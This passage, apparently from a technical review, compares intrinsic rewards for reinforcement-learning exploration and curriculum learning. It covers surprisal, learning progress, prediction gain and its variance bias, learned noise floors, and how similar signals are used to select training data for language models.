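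Suppose an agent spends its first iteration in room A, and the model then improves on room A. In the second iteration, half the episodes return to A and half enter room B for the first time. The transitions in A earn a reward, even if the model has little more to learn from them. The transitions in B will produce the next improvement, but on average they earn about zero, because the old and updated models predict B equally badly unless something learned in A happens to apply there. The improvement on B is rewarded only in the third iteration, and only if the updated policy still goes there. Surprisal would have rewarded the first visits to B, as would Schmidhuber's definition if the model learned something from them.

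With this order of steps, one-step progress can keep an agent in an area where its model has been improving, but it does little to bring the agent to a new one. The agent depends on chance or generalisation to reach new areas.

New data also contributes less to the model's next improvement as the memory fills. On most of the control tasks, the agent collected 5,000 transitions per iteration, and each model update drew 5,000 from a memory with room for 5 million. By the hundredth iteration the memory held 500,000 transitions, so a uniform sample would include about 50 of the newest 5,000. Almost all of the improvement rewarded in the following iteration would have come from older data.

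Achiam and Sastry limited how much the model could change in one update, so the size of the one-step reward depends partly on that limit as well as on what there is to learn. On most control tasks, they capped the average divergence between successive models at 0.001.

### Rescaling the bonus

Surprisal can be large early in training and small later. To keep it in proportion to the external reward, Achiam and Sastry recompute the weight $\eta$ for each batch:

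$$\eta = \frac{\eta_0}{\max(1, |\bar r|)},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average intrinsic reward in the batch and $\eta_0$ is the size they want for the average bonus. If the average surprisal is 20 nats, the agent divides by 20, and the average bonus is $\eta_0$. If it falls to 5 nats, the average bonus is still $\eta_0$. Only below 1 nat does the bonus begin to fade. For much of training, then, a surprisal agent may not become bored at all, and the reward only tells it which transitions in the batch were more surprising than others. Learning progress does fade.

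On most control tasks $\eta_0$ was 0.001, so the bonuses in a 500-step episode added up to at most about 0.5 on average. In MountainCar, where the agent has to drive a car out of a valley, the external reward for success was 1.

Both intrinsic rewards can be negative. Progress is negative wherever the newer model predicts worse than the older one, and surprisal can be negative when the model predicts a continuous quantity very precisely. In games where the agent can die, a negative bonus at every step would encourage it to die early. Achiam and Sastry therefore raise all the bonuses when their average is negative, until it reaches zero. As a result, in a batch where the model has mostly got worse, a transition on which it got only slightly worse can earn a positive reward for learning progress.

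### The resemblance to Bayesian surprise

*Bayesian surprise* is another name for information gain. Achiam and Sastry use Bayes' rule to write it as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \text{after}}\big[\log p(s'|s,a,\theta)\big] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \text{before}}\big[p(s'|s,a,\theta)\big],$$

where "before" and "after" refer to the learner's beliefs about the parameters before and after it observes the transition. Like k-step progress, this subtracts an older log-probability of the outcome from a newer one. Their claim is modest. They note that their own updates are not Bayesian and use batches, and say only that the two quantities might carry similar information.

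If a learner really is Bayesian, its prediction gain on an observation is at least as large as its information gain. This is because the prediction gain is the log of its average prediction after the observation minus the log of its average prediction before, and the log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, proved the inequality for Bayesian mixtures of models that never lower the probability of something they have just seen. Their models predict which states occur, not what follows an action. Elmoznino and colleagues proved a similar result for series of experiments in which each outcome depends on the chosen action but not on earlier outcomes. The difference between the two gains disappears as the learner becomes certain, and so does the information gain.

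A coin shows the difference. Suppose it lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the learner considers both equally likely. After one head, the learner is 90% sure that the coin favours heads, an information gain of 0.53 bits. Its predicted probability of heads has risen from 0.5 to 0.82, so its prediction gain on that toss is 0.71 bits.

Both proofs assume that the learner has already updated on the observation it is scoring. In Achiam and Sastry's algorithm, the model has not, so the theorems do not cover the 2017 reward. For the coin, the algorithm's reward is equivalent to comparing the old and new predictions on the next toss, where the learner can expect a gain of 0.32 bits, less than the information gain. Another difference is that information gain rewards the observation that changed the learner's beliefs, whereas k-step progress rewards later observations in places where the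 predictions have already changed.

Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, had built a reward on information gain itself. Their network keeps a probability distribution over each of its weights. For every new transition, the method estimates how that transition alone would change the distribution, and the reward is the divergence between the changed distribution and the original. Houthooft and colleagues also relate this reward to Schmidhuber's compression progress, which would equal the same divergence with its two arguments swapped if the network's distribution over weights were exact rather than approximate. They tried both versions and found no significant difference.

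VIME assigns credit more precisely, but this takes more computation. It needs a separate gradient calculation for each transition, while surprisal and k-step progress need only predictions, which are easy to compute in parallel. Achiam and Sastry timed fifteen iterations of one control task on a laptop. The iterations took 6 minutes 21 seconds with VIME, 3 minutes 23 seconds with surprisal, and 1 minute 51 seconds with no bonus, so VIME added about three times as much time as surprisal did. Achiam and Sastry did not time learning progress, which needs a second set of predictions from the old copy of the model.

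### The experiments of 2017

Achiam and Sastry tested their rewards on five control tasks and four Atari games, with ten runs per method for both. In the control tasks, the agent received an external reward only after doing something difficult, such as swinging a pole upright or moving a simulated cheetah five units forward. In the games, the agent received the console's 128 bytes of memory as input instead of the screen image. They compared surprisal and learning progress with no bonus. On the control tasks, they also compared them with a bonus based on the size of the prediction error and with Houthooft and colleagues' published results for VIME.

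Without a bonus, the median score on every control task was zero. Surprisal did well on all five tasks, and one-step progress succeeded on two, the pole and the cheetah. With either bonus, the agent learned faster than with VIME on the cheetah but had a lower median score on the pole. On the hardest task, in which a swimming robot has to learn to move and then gather pellets, surprisal reached about the same median as VIME after 1,000 iterations, with more variation between runs. The VIME curve for that task came from only two runs. Achiam and Sastry did not try learning progress there because it had failed on the easier task of just swimming.

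On MountainCar, the model converged so early that the progress reward was exactly zero, leaving the agent with nothing to guide it out of the valley. An exact zero means the two models gave identical predictions. One possible cause is the training rule, which leaves the parameters unchanged when it finds no step that improves them. Whatever the cause, a model can stop changing while there are still states it has never been trained on. Surprisal from an untrained model was enough to solve this task.

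Ten-step progress ($k = 10$) did much worse than one-step progress ($k = 1$) on the control tasks, but the two performed almost the same on the games. Achiam and Sastry could not explain this. Ten-step progress rewards old improvements for longer, which might account for its poor results on the control tasks but would not explain why the games were unaffected.

On the Atari games the differences were smaller:

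- In Pong, which the agent could learn without a bonus, the intrinsic rewards neither helped nor hurt.
- In BankHeist, learning progress did best. Agents reached high scores almost 20% sooner than without a bonus, compared with 10% sooner for surprisal.
- In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road before it scores, 6 of 10 runs found the reward with no bonus, 8 with learning progress and all 10 with surprisal.
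- In Venture, a large maze with enemies, both bonuses helped substantially, and surprisal did best.

The Freeway numbers don't clearly separate the methods. With ten runs per method, a difference between 6 and 8 could easily be chance, and even the difference between 6 and 10 is not significant at the usual threshold (p ≈ 0.09 on Fisher's exact test).

Achiam and Sastry concluded that surprisal worked best overall. But all the control tasks were deterministic, so omitting the entropy term could not hurt surprisal there. Learning progress still had its gap and gained nothing from its immunity to noise. The Atari games had some randomness, because the emulator repeated each action for a random number of frames, but they had no special source of noise, like a noisy TV, that the agent could seek out. The experiments also measured only external return, so they show that surprisal helped agents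 find rewards in these environments, but not which bonus produced the more accurate model.

### Later comparisons

Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025) got the same ranking in *WorldLLM*, a more recent experiment that measured the model's predictions. A language model predicted the results of actions in a text game about growing plants and animals. Its weights were fixed, and it learned through changes to the written hypotheses in its prompt. They scored its predictions over training on a fixed test set, where 1 was perfect and 0 was no better than having no hypotheses. On the step of growing a plant, the score was 0.62 when the agent's reward was surprisal, 0.34 when its actions were random and −0.07 when its reward was one-step progress. The agent rewarded for progress mostly collected trivial movements.

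In this comparison, Levy and colleagues took the absolute value of progress, so their agent also received a reward when the predictions got worse. The more complex transitions in their game also had longer descriptions, which are harder for a language model to predict. Surprisal therefore happened to rank transitions by how advanced they were, and Levy and colleagues do not expect it to have this advantage in more complex environments.

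Elmoznino and colleagues trained agents to play Mastermind, in which the player works out a secret colour code from feedback on each guess. In the ordinary game, a surprisal reward did about as well as training directly for the task. When they made one colour noisy, so that guesses containing it could receive misleading feedback, the surprisal reward did worse than random guessing, while a progress reward that scored each observation after learning from it still did well.

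Kim and colleagues tested the 2017 progress reward, with an interval of one update, in a simulated room where the agent could choose what to watch. In one version, three of the four things to watch moved at random and the fourth behaved in a way the model could learn. Across eight such learnable behaviours, an agent rewarded for prediction error fixated on the noise every time, and its model ended up worse than that of an agent that looked at random. The progress agent never fixated on the noise, and its final performance averaged about 2.5 times that of the random agent.

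But in a more varied room, the progress agent showed no clear preference for the learnable behaviour in seven of the eight cases. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the short interval between the two models, which were one update apart and often too similar to produce a useful reward. When they replaced the old copy with a slowly moving average of all past parameters, the agent preferred the learnable behaviour in every case.

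## What the drop in loss from one update measures

Achiam and Sastry's agent scores transitions its model has not yet trained on, whereas the simplest form of prediction gain scores the sample the model has just trained on. A small enough update will almost certainly reduce the loss on that sample, because it is designed to do so, but the model may be no better at predicting the next sample from the same source.

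In *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, Graves and colleagues worked out how much of the measured drop is real progress. A neural network has a fixed list of tasks to learn, and before every update an algorithm picks the task that supplies the next batch of examples. They treat this choice as a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem in which each option gives an uncertain reward and the algorithm has to find out which option is currently best. The reward is a measure of the network's progress. This setting is simpler than exploration because the algorithm can draw as many samples from a task as it likes, whereas an agent in a maze can get a second sample of a transition only by going back and repeating the action.

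### Five ways to score an update

Graves and colleagues compare five rewards based on the loss. In each case the network trains on a sample $x$ from the chosen task, which changes its parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. The rewards differ in which sample is used to compute the loss.

| Signal | Sample scored | Reward | Cost on top of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction gain | $x$ itself | $L(x,\theta) - L(x,\theta')$ | One more evaluation of the loss |
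| Gradient prediction gain | $x$ itself, before the update only | $\lVert \nabla L(x,\theta) \rVert^2$ | Almost none |
| Self prediction gain | A new $x'$ from the same task | $L(x',\theta) - L(x',\theta')$ | A new sample and two evaluations |
| Target prediction gain | A new $x'$ from the target task | $L(x',\theta) - L(x',\theta')$ | The same, plus access to the target task |
| Mean prediction gain | A new $x'$ from a task picked at random | $L(x',\theta) - L(x',\theta')$ | The same, plus access to every task |

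Prediction gain in this narrow sense is a *same-sample gain*, and self prediction gain is a *fresh-sample gain*. Gradient prediction gain estimates the same-sample gain from the gradient, the vector of the loss's slopes with respect to each parameter. Training already computes the gradient, so this signal takes little extra computation. Target prediction gain suits a network that must do well on one final task, and mean prediction gain suits one that must do well on average across all tasks.

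Before passing the raw signal to the bandit, Graves and colleagues divide it by the time needed to process the sample, so a slow task has to yield more progress than a quick one to earn the same reward. They then rescale the result so that the 20th percentile of past rewards becomes −1 and the 80th becomes 1, and clip values outside that range. The bandit's reward therefore depends only on how a gain compares with earlier gains, and the bandit can still strongly prefer some tasks after all the gains have become small.

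### Why the same-sample gain includes variance

Suppose the network takes a step of size $\alpha$ against the gradient, so that $\theta' = \theta - \alpha\, g(x)$, where $g(x)$ is the gradient on the training sample. For a small step, a first-order expansion gives the drop in loss on any sample $z$:

$$L(z,\theta) - L(z,\theta') \approx \alpha\, g(z) \cdot g(x).$$

If $z$ is the training sample, the drop is $\alpha \lVert g(x) \rVert^2$, which is never negative. If $z$ is a fresh sample from the same task, the drop is positive when the gradients on the two samples point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite ones.

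The average over many samples separates the two measures. Let $\bar g$ be the average gradient on the task and $V$ the variance of the gradient, which is the average of $\lVert g(x) - \bar g \rVert^2$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{fresh-sample gain}] \approx \alpha \lVert \bar g \rVert^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{same-sample gain}] \approx \alpha \lVert \bar g \rVert^2 + \alpha V.$$

The true progress, $\alpha \lVert \bar g \rVert^2$, is the expected fall in the expected loss on the task. The fresh-sample gain is an unbiased estimate of it. The same-sample gain adds a variance term, $\alpha V$, so between two tasks with equal progress, it is larger for the one whose gradients vary more between samples. The final formula in Graves and colleagues' paper omits the $\alpha$ in front of $V$, although the paper's earlier steps imply it. This factor matters because it makes the bias shrink when the network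 takes smaller steps.

Gradient variance can come from noise, but also from a task that consists of many different learnable exercises, whose gradients point in many directions. A network that memorises each exercise as it arrives can produce large same-sample gains on such a task without improving on the exercises it has yet to see.

### A learnable number and a noisy one

A one-parameter model shows how large the bias can be. The model predicts a number $m$, its loss on a sample $y$ is $(y-m)^2/2$, and each update moves $m$ a tenth of the way to $y$. The update leaves 0.9 of the error and therefore 0.81 of the loss, so the same-sample gain is $0.095\,(y-m)^2$.

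Suppose the model keeps a separate $m$ for each of two sources. The learnable source always produces the same number, and its $m$ is off by 1. The other produces pure noise with a standard deviation of 3, and its $m$ already equals the mean.

| Average over samples | Learnable source | Pure noise |
|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate, same sample | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| Same-sample gain | 0.095 | 0.855 |
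| First-order estimate, fresh sample | 0.100 | 0 |
| Fresh-sample gain | 0.095 | −0.045 |

On the learnable source all samples are identical, so both measures give 0.095. On the noise the average squared error is 9, so the same-sample gain is nine times as large, even though there is nothing left to learn. The update makes the model worse because it moves $m$ away from the true mean by a tenth of the noise in the sample, which raises the expected loss by 0.01 × 9 / 2 = 0.045 on average.

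The first-order estimate doesn't include this damage because it leaves out curvature. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, gives the exact version, which subtracts half the squared step size times the curvature of the loss along the update. In the example, this correction is 0.005 on the learnable source and 0.045 on the noise. It changes both measures by the same amount, so their difference on the noise is exactly 0.9, as given by the formula $\alpha V$.

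The totals over many visits differ even more. Gains on the learnable source shrink by a factor of 0.81 with each visit and add up to 0.5, its entire starting loss. After many visits to the noise, $m$ fluctuates around the mean at a typical distance of 0.69, and the same-sample gain averages 0.90 per visit for as long as the agent stays. One visit to the noise therefore yields more on average than the learnable source yields in total. The expected loss does not fall during this time, because each update lowers the loss on one sample and the next sample starts with a high loss again.

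An agent with this reward and this learner would therefore watch a noisy TV indefinitely, which progress rewards are supposed to prevent. Schmidhuber's whole-history measure would avoid this, because it also counts how much each update worsens the predictions of all the earlier samples.

The fresh-sample gain removes the bias, but it can be hard to measure. Suppose the noise takes only the values 3 and −3, with equal probability. The same-sample gain is then always 0.855, while the fresh-sample gain is 0.855 when the second sample matches the first and −0.945 when it does not. The fresh-sample gain averages −0.045, but the agent would need about 165 measurements for the difference between this average and the learnable source's 0.095 to reach twice the standard error. Graves and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance, in which the fresh-sample gain has less bias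 but more variance. The trade-off does not hold for every kind of noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, the same-sample gain varies more, with a standard deviation of 1.21 against 0.90 for the fresh-sample gain.

### Batches and step sizes

The bias is $\alpha V$, so larger batches or smaller steps reduce it. The variance of an averaged gradient is inversely proportional to the batch size, a standard result that *Dissecting Adam* (2017) uses to estimate gradient variances. With 32 samples per batch, the same-sample gain on the noise drops from 0.855 to 0.027, well below the 0.095 of the learnable source, so the agent would start there. But after seven visits the gain on that source has fallen to 0.022 and the noise has the higher gain again, so larger batches only delay the problem.

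The variance can also change while the network trains. In *A Study of Gradient Variance in Deep Learning* (2020), Faghri, Duvenaud and colleagues found that it increased during training on common benchmarks. *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that it rose on the photograph datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but fell on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Where the variance rises, the bias grows as real progress slows. Faghri and colleagues also found higher variance with smaller learning rates, which would offset some of the benefit of smaller steps.

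The model in the example keeps reacting to noise forever because its step size is fixed. *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) tested learners of this kind in a bandit task with four sources to sample: a constant number, a slowly drifting one, and two that were pure noise around a fixed mean. One of the 14 rewards it compared was the distance the learner moved its prediction. For a fixed step size, the same-sample gain is proportional to the square of that distance.

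With a fixed step size, this reward kept the bandit on the noisy sources. Linke and colleagues then gave each learner Autostep, which reduces the step size when successive errors keep changing sign and leaves it large when they share a sign. Movement on the noisy sources died down, and the bandit came to favour the drifting number, where there was always something new to learn. With this reward, the average prediction error was 0.108, the lowest for any of the rewards, compared with 0.292 for a reward based on squared error. These results use the best settings from a very large search, but the reward based on movement was not very sensitive to Autostep's own setting.

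They conclude that simple measures of how much a learner changes can work well if the learner stops changing when it can make no more progress. Bhaskara and Wang correct the reward instead of modifying the learner, using a learned noise floor, and Hou and colleagues do so using a learned estimate of the previous model's error.

An ideal Bayesian learner takes smaller steps as it gathers evidence. In the example, a learner that predicts the average of all the samples so far moves only a hundredth of the way toward the new sample on its hundredth visit, so its same-sample gain on the noise is about 0.09 instead of 0.90.

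Elmoznino and colleagues proved that, for such learners, a reward based on later samples is biased in the opposite direction from the same-sample gain. This reward compares the learner's predictions for the rest of the episode with and without the current observation. On average it is smaller than the information gain, because later observations would have revealed some of the same facts. The proof covers the same kind of experiments as their result for prediction gain.

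They tested both rewards on estimating an unknown function from noisy measurements, with the noise arranged in a checkerboard pattern. Policies trained on either reward collected data as useful as the data collected by a policy trained directly on the accuracy of the final estimate. In their other experiments, the better reward varied by environment. The same-sample gain is therefore not always a poor reward, and how well it works depends largely on how the learner handles noise.

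### Results on three curricula

Graves and colleagues tested their signals on three sets of tasks, with ten runs for each signal. The networks were LSTMs, which process sequences one element at a time. The researchers also tested a second family of rewards, called *complexity gains*, which measure the growth in the information stored in the network's weights instead of the fall in its loss.

For the first set, Graves and colleagues fitted eleven statistical models to the King James Bible and generated a million characters of artificial text from each. The models predicted each character from a maximum of 0 to 10 previous characters. Text from models that used more previous characters has more structure and almost always less entropy. All the loss-based signals they plotted led the bandit first to the simpler text and then gradually toward the more structured text. If the bias had dominated,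 prediction gain should have kept the bandit on the most random text, but it did not. The early preference for simple text is not evidence of bias either, because self prediction gain produced it too. Some of the complexity gains led the bandit to the most structured text faster and more decisively. But this experiment only illustrates how the signals behave, because the most efficient way for a network to learn the most structured text is to train only on that text.

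In the second set, the network read a sequence of random bit patterns and had to reproduce it a given number of times. The length and the number of repeats each ranged from 1 to 13, which made 169 tasks, and the target was the hardest combination. The network learned somewhat faster with prediction gain, self prediction gain or target prediction gain than with tasks chosen uniformly at random, especially early on. With gradient prediction gain, it learned much more slowly than with uniform sampling. A network that trained only on the target task learned nothing. With the best complexity gain, the network solved the target about twice as fast as with uniform sampling, but it was trained by a different method, which maintains a probability distribution over the weights.

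The third set was bAbI, a collection of 20 types of question about short stories. A network completed a task when it got fewer than 5% of the questions wrong. Prediction gain clearly improved on uniform sampling in both speed and the number of tasks completed. Training with it concentrated on "Path Finding", one of the harder tasks, until the network had solved it. Self prediction gain helped in the same ways but less, and the other loss-based signals were about as good as uniform sampling or worse.

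Prediction gain, the biased signal, did best on bAbI and was at least competitive elsewhere. Graves and colleagues call it the most consistent signal for ordinary training and conclude that learning progress is best assessed locally. *Task Selection Policies for Multitask Learning* (2019) adopted prediction gain as a reward for this reason.

But these experiments were a weak test of the bias. In the copying and question tasks the input determines the correct output, so there is little pure noise for the bandit to favor. Every batch held 16 or 32 sequences from a single task, which reduces the variance of the gradient. The networks also trained with RMSProp, which scales each step by the recent size of the gradients, whereas the derivation assumes a plain gradient step. The poor results for gradient prediction gain are harder to explain by variance alone, since prediction gain has the same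 variance term. Graves and colleagues attribute them to the first-order approximation.

*Gradient-Momentum Coupling* tests the squared gradient with much more noise. A bandit chose among four groups of CIFAR-10 photographs, and an image classifier learned to predict their labels. In one group the labels were always correct. In the others, the experimenters drew a new label at random from two, three or four possibilities each time an image appeared. The score was the area under the classifier's loss curve, measured on equal numbers of images from each group and scaled so that uniform sampling scored 1.00. Lower scores are better. Prediction error as a reward scored 1.23, and the squared gradient scored 1.07. The squared gradient was less vulnerable to noise than prediction error, but the classifier would have learned faster if the bandit had picked groups at random.

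Uniform sampling was also a strong competitor in Graves and colleagues' experiments. They suggest that a network trained on a mixture of tasks follows a kind of curriculum anyway, because the tasks on which it is improving fastest dominate the gradients. *Aioli* (2024) reports that a balanced mixture is also hard to beat when language models learn from several groups of text. Every earlier method for adjusting the mixture did worse than a fixed, balanced one on at least one of six datasets, by up to 6.9 points of perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Aioli's method beat the balanced mixture on all six, but by only 0.27 points on average.

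### Prediction gain in speech recognition

*A Bandit Approach to Curriculum Generation for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Kuznetsova, Kumar and Tyers, 2021) compared the same-sample and fresh-sample gains on real recordings. The researchers adapted an English speech recogniser to Tatar, a Turkic language for which they had 27 hours of speech. They sorted the training recordings into five levels of difficulty by how much a standard program could compress the audio files, since noisy recordings compress less. Two bandit algorithms, UCB1 and EXP3, chose the level for each batch.

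| Bandit | Reward | Word error | Character error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | Prediction gain | 86.53% | 29.43% |
| UCB1 | Self prediction gain | 85.19% | 30.00% |
| EXP3 | Prediction gain | 85.76% | 28.84% |
| EXP3 | Self prediction gain | 85.91% | 30.33% |

All four did far better than training in random order, which gave a word error of 94.62%. They did about as well as a conventional curriculum with the same five levels, which gave 85.99%, but needed 10 passes through the data instead of 25. Neither reward was clearly better. Self prediction gain gave the lowest word error, and prediction gain gave the lower character error with both bandits. The differences are small, and Kuznetsova and colleagues report only their best configurations, with no measure of variation between runs.

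The order in which the bandit chose the levels is more informative. With UCB1, it chose the noisier recordings first when rewarded with prediction gain, and moved from easy recordings to hard ones when rewarded with self prediction gain. One would expect this pattern if prediction gain partly measured variance. Kuznetsova and colleagues suggest instead that harder examples contain more information for the network to learn. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations because the noisier recordings were also longer. They also examined the order only in the last pass, when the network had converged, and saw no such pattern with EXP3.

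The 2021 comparison's formula for self prediction gain differs from the one in the table of five signals. It subtracts the loss on the new batch after the update from the loss on the *training* batch before the update. This is still unbiased, but it adds the difference in difficulty between the two batches to every measurement. In the example with bell-curve noise, this would raise the standard deviation of the gain from 0.9 to 9. The formula may be a misprint, since *Curriculum optimization for low-resource speech recognition* (2022), a follow-up that uses self prediction gain because it is unbiased, gives the usual one. If it is not a misprint, the added noise put self prediction gain at a disadvantage in the 2021 comparison.

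### Scoring an update on the target

Graves and colleagues give two reasons why the gain on a target task may be a poor reward, even when the aim is to do well on that task. The gain has high variance, and a network may be unable to improve on a difficult target early in training, so it should first practise on something it can master. In the copying experiment, learning to copy three patterns once may barely change the loss on thirteen patterns repeated thirteen times, even if the network needs the first skill to acquire the second. Target gain correctly measures the next update's effect on the target, but not what that update makes possible later. This objection is not decisive, because target gain still beat uniform sampling in the same experiment.

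Researchers now routinely use target gain to select training data for language models. Yu, Das and Xiong (2024), in *MATES*, measured it directly. They trained a partly trained model for one step on a single example and recorded the change in its loss on LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts a missing word. Each score took about 2.5 seconds on one processor for a model with a billion parameters, which was too slow to score every document, so they trained a much smaller network to predict the scores and used its predictions to choose the data. Average accuracy on nine other tests rose from 46.4% with random data to 47.5%, and the model matched the results of random selection with 43% of the computation.

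An example's usefulness changed quickly during training. A passage about American football ranked second of 80,000 examples after 20,000 steps, but about 23,000th after 30,000. Selecting examples by their scores at a single point in training gave lower accuracy, especially early on. This supports Graves and colleagues' point that the best data depends on the stage of training, but the experiment's conditions favour target gain. The model had already trained on random text for 10,000 steps before the first selection, and LAMBADA is a text prediction task, so progress on ordinary text is likely to show up there immediately. *LESS* (2024), which selects examples for teaching models to follow instructions, also starts by training briefly on random data.

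The expansion used to derive the bias also makes it possible to estimate target gain with less computation. Because $g(z) \cdot g(x)$ is symmetric in $z$ and $x$, training on $x$ lowers the loss on $z$ about as much as training on $z$ lowers the loss on $x$. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025), in *Train on Validation (ToV)*, therefore train briefly on the target examples and look for the candidate examples whose loss changes most. With the 36,864 candidates and 1,024 target examples in their experiments, direct scoring would take about 38 million loss evaluations, while the reversed calculation takes about 74,000 per round of scoring, plus one pass of training on the target examples. In most of their experiments, the selected data led to a lower target loss than data chosen by competing methods.

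This product still depends on the length of the gradients, so a noisy example with a large gradient can get a high score by chance. *GradAlign* (2026), which selects problems for reinforcement learning of language models, compared the product with the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which ignores their length. The cosine worked better when half of the rewards were noise.

Scoring examples one at a time also captures little of how they work together. Two nearly identical examples may both have a high target gain, but the second adds little once the model has trained on the first. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore such interactions. *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* (2026) scores examples by the expected one-step fall in held-out loss, but also accounts for the examples already chosen for the batch.

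Even an accurate measurement of target gain is not always the best guide for choosing training data. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for methods that estimate the influence of training data, included the directly measured scores from *MATES* instead of the small network's approximation. They came second to a classifier that rates the educational quality of a text, regardless of what the model has already learned.

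## Noise and the estimate of what is still learnable

A fresh sample removes the same-sample bias, but an exploring agent can rarely get one. Two recent methods need only a single outcome because they compare the error with a different baseline. Curiosity-Critic subtracts a learned estimate of the noise floor, while Learning Progress Monitoring uses a prediction of how large the error would have been before the last model update. Experiments with both methods include environments with a source of pure noise, so they also test the claim that a progress reward does not reward noise.

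### A grid that is half noise

Bhaskara and Wang built a grid of 30 by 30 cells, where each cell shows the agent a picture of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in the left half has a fixed picture, and neighbouring cells show shifted copies of each other's pictures, so the agent's model can transfer some of what it learns between them. Cells in the right half show a new random picture on every visit. The agent starts on the noisy side of the border and moves one cell at a time. The model predicts the picture from the cell's row and column and takes one training step per move. The final score is the model's average error on the 450 learnable cells after 35,000 moves, measured as the distance between the predicted and actual pictures. An untrained model scores about 7.

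The experiments used five random seeds for every reward. Two of the rewards use *random network distillation* (RND), which rewards the agent for its error in predicting the output of a fixed, random network. This error mostly measures how unfamiliar an input is.

| Reward | Final error | Share of last 5,000 moves in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.114 | about 0% |
| RND on the pictures | 6.842 | 1.3% |
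| Rarely visited cells | 5.588 | 58.7% |
| One-step error reduction | 2.939 | 32.2% |
| None (random moves) | 2.348 | 42.6% |
| RND on the cell's position | 2.220 | 52.8% |
| Error minus learned floor, one entry per cell | 1.912 | 32.0% |
| Error minus learned floor, neural network | 1.858 | 70.9% |
| Error minus true floor | 1.736 | 95.3% |

One-step error reduction did far better than prediction error but worse than random moves. With five runs each, the difference from random moves could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.06 on a t-test), although four of the five random runs ended with a lower error than any one-step run. Random moves are also a strong baseline in this grid because it has no walls and the learnable half is next to the starting cell.

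The agent spent less time in the learnable half than the random agent did, which suggests that noisy cells gave too much reward on average, as the same-sample bias would cause. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the result to the variance of the one-step reward, but variance alone should have made the agent wander much as the random one did.

The time an agent spent in the learnable half doesn't fully explain its final error. The agent rewarded for rarely visited cells spent more time there than the random agent but learned much less. Late in training, the agent with one floor entry per cell spent as little time there as the one-step agent, but it ended with a far lower error. The final errors presumably also depended on which learnable cells each agent visited, and when.

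Schmidhuber's 1991 reward uses a confidence network that averages over many visits. The grid experiment tested a one-step reward without this averaging, so it doesn't show how the 1991 reward would have done.

### From total improvement to a learned floor

The derivation of Curiosity-Critic starts from the improvement over everything the agent has seen:

$$r_t = \sum_{t' \le t} \big[ e_{t'}(\theta_t) - e_{t'}(\theta_{t+1}) \big],$$

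where $e_{t'}(\theta)$ is the error of the model with parameters $\theta$ on the transition from step $t'$. This is Schmidhuber's whole-history reward with summed prediction error as the cost, and it has the same drawback: the agent has to re-evaluate its whole past at every step.

Adding up the rewards over a whole run of $T$ steps makes most of the work unnecessary. Consider the transition from step 5. It contributes its error before the update at step 5 minus its error after it, then the same difference for the update at step 6, and so on. Each "after" cancels the next "before". All that remains is the error at step 5 minus the error of the final model:

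$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \big[ e_t(\theta_t) - e_t(\theta_{T+1}) \big].$$

The agent can therefore treat each bracket on the right as the reward for one step.

The cancellation is exact only if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, a term with the negative weight $1 - 1/\gamma$ remains, so the discounted form of the right-hand side is an upper bound on the discounted improvement. Bhaskara and Wang show that the gap closes as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but in a long run $\gamma$ has to be extremely close to 1 for the gap to be small. If the error is 1 on every transition and never falls, the improvement is zero, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ and 35,000 steps the bound is about 100. Bhaskara and Wang use the limit only to derive the reward, and allow the policy to discount it as usual. A policy that discounts it no longer maximises the discounted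 improvement that the derivation started from.

The final model does not exist while the agent is exploring, so they make two replacements. They substitute a model trained without limit for the final one, and that model's average error for its error on a single outcome. The reward becomes

$$r_t \approx e_t(\theta_t) - \mathbb{E}\big[e_t(\theta_\infty)\big],$$

which is the current error above the noise floor. Schmidhuber's original error reward and one-step error reduction are the special cases with a floor of zero and a floor equal to the error just after the update.

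The rearrangement preserves the total but changes which action gets the credit. In the original sum, an action earned the improvement that its own update caused across the whole history. It now earns all later improvement on its own transition, whichever updates cause it. With the switch to an endlessly trained model, the agent also earns a reward for improvement that is possible but may never happen.

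### What an update on noise does to the error

The derivation also assumes that, on average, an update on pure noise leaves the error on noisy transitions unchanged. This seems to conflict with the same-sample bias, since the sum includes the transition the model has just trained on.

The noise source from the previous section shows where the assumption holds. Once the model's prediction has settled into fluctuating around the mean, each update still lowers the loss on the latest sample by 0.90 on average. But it also moves the prediction away from earlier samples, raising the loss on them by 0.90 in total. Almost all of this increase is on recent samples, which the prediction had been following.

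The assumption therefore holds over the whole history but not for the latest transition alone. One-step error reduction is a special case of the formula that keeps only the latest transition, so it leaves out the losses on earlier transitions that would have cancelled its gain on noise.

### What the critic learns

Since the agent does not know the floor, a second network, the *critic*, learns to estimate it. After each model update, the critic trains to predict the updated model's error on the transition just seen. The agent's reward is the error before the update minus the critic's estimate. Bhaskara and Wang argue that the critic has an easier task than the world model, because it predicts one number instead of 200 pixels. On the noisy cells, the critic's estimate came within 5% of the true floor after 400 steps.

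But the critic's training target is the same post-update error that the one-step reward subtracts. If the critic perfectly predicted the current average error after an update for every transition, the average reward would be the average error before the update minus the average error after it, which is one-step error reduction again. On a learnable cell with an error of 1 that falls by a tenth per visit, this critic would predict 0.9 and the reward would be 0.1, even though all of the error could still be removed.

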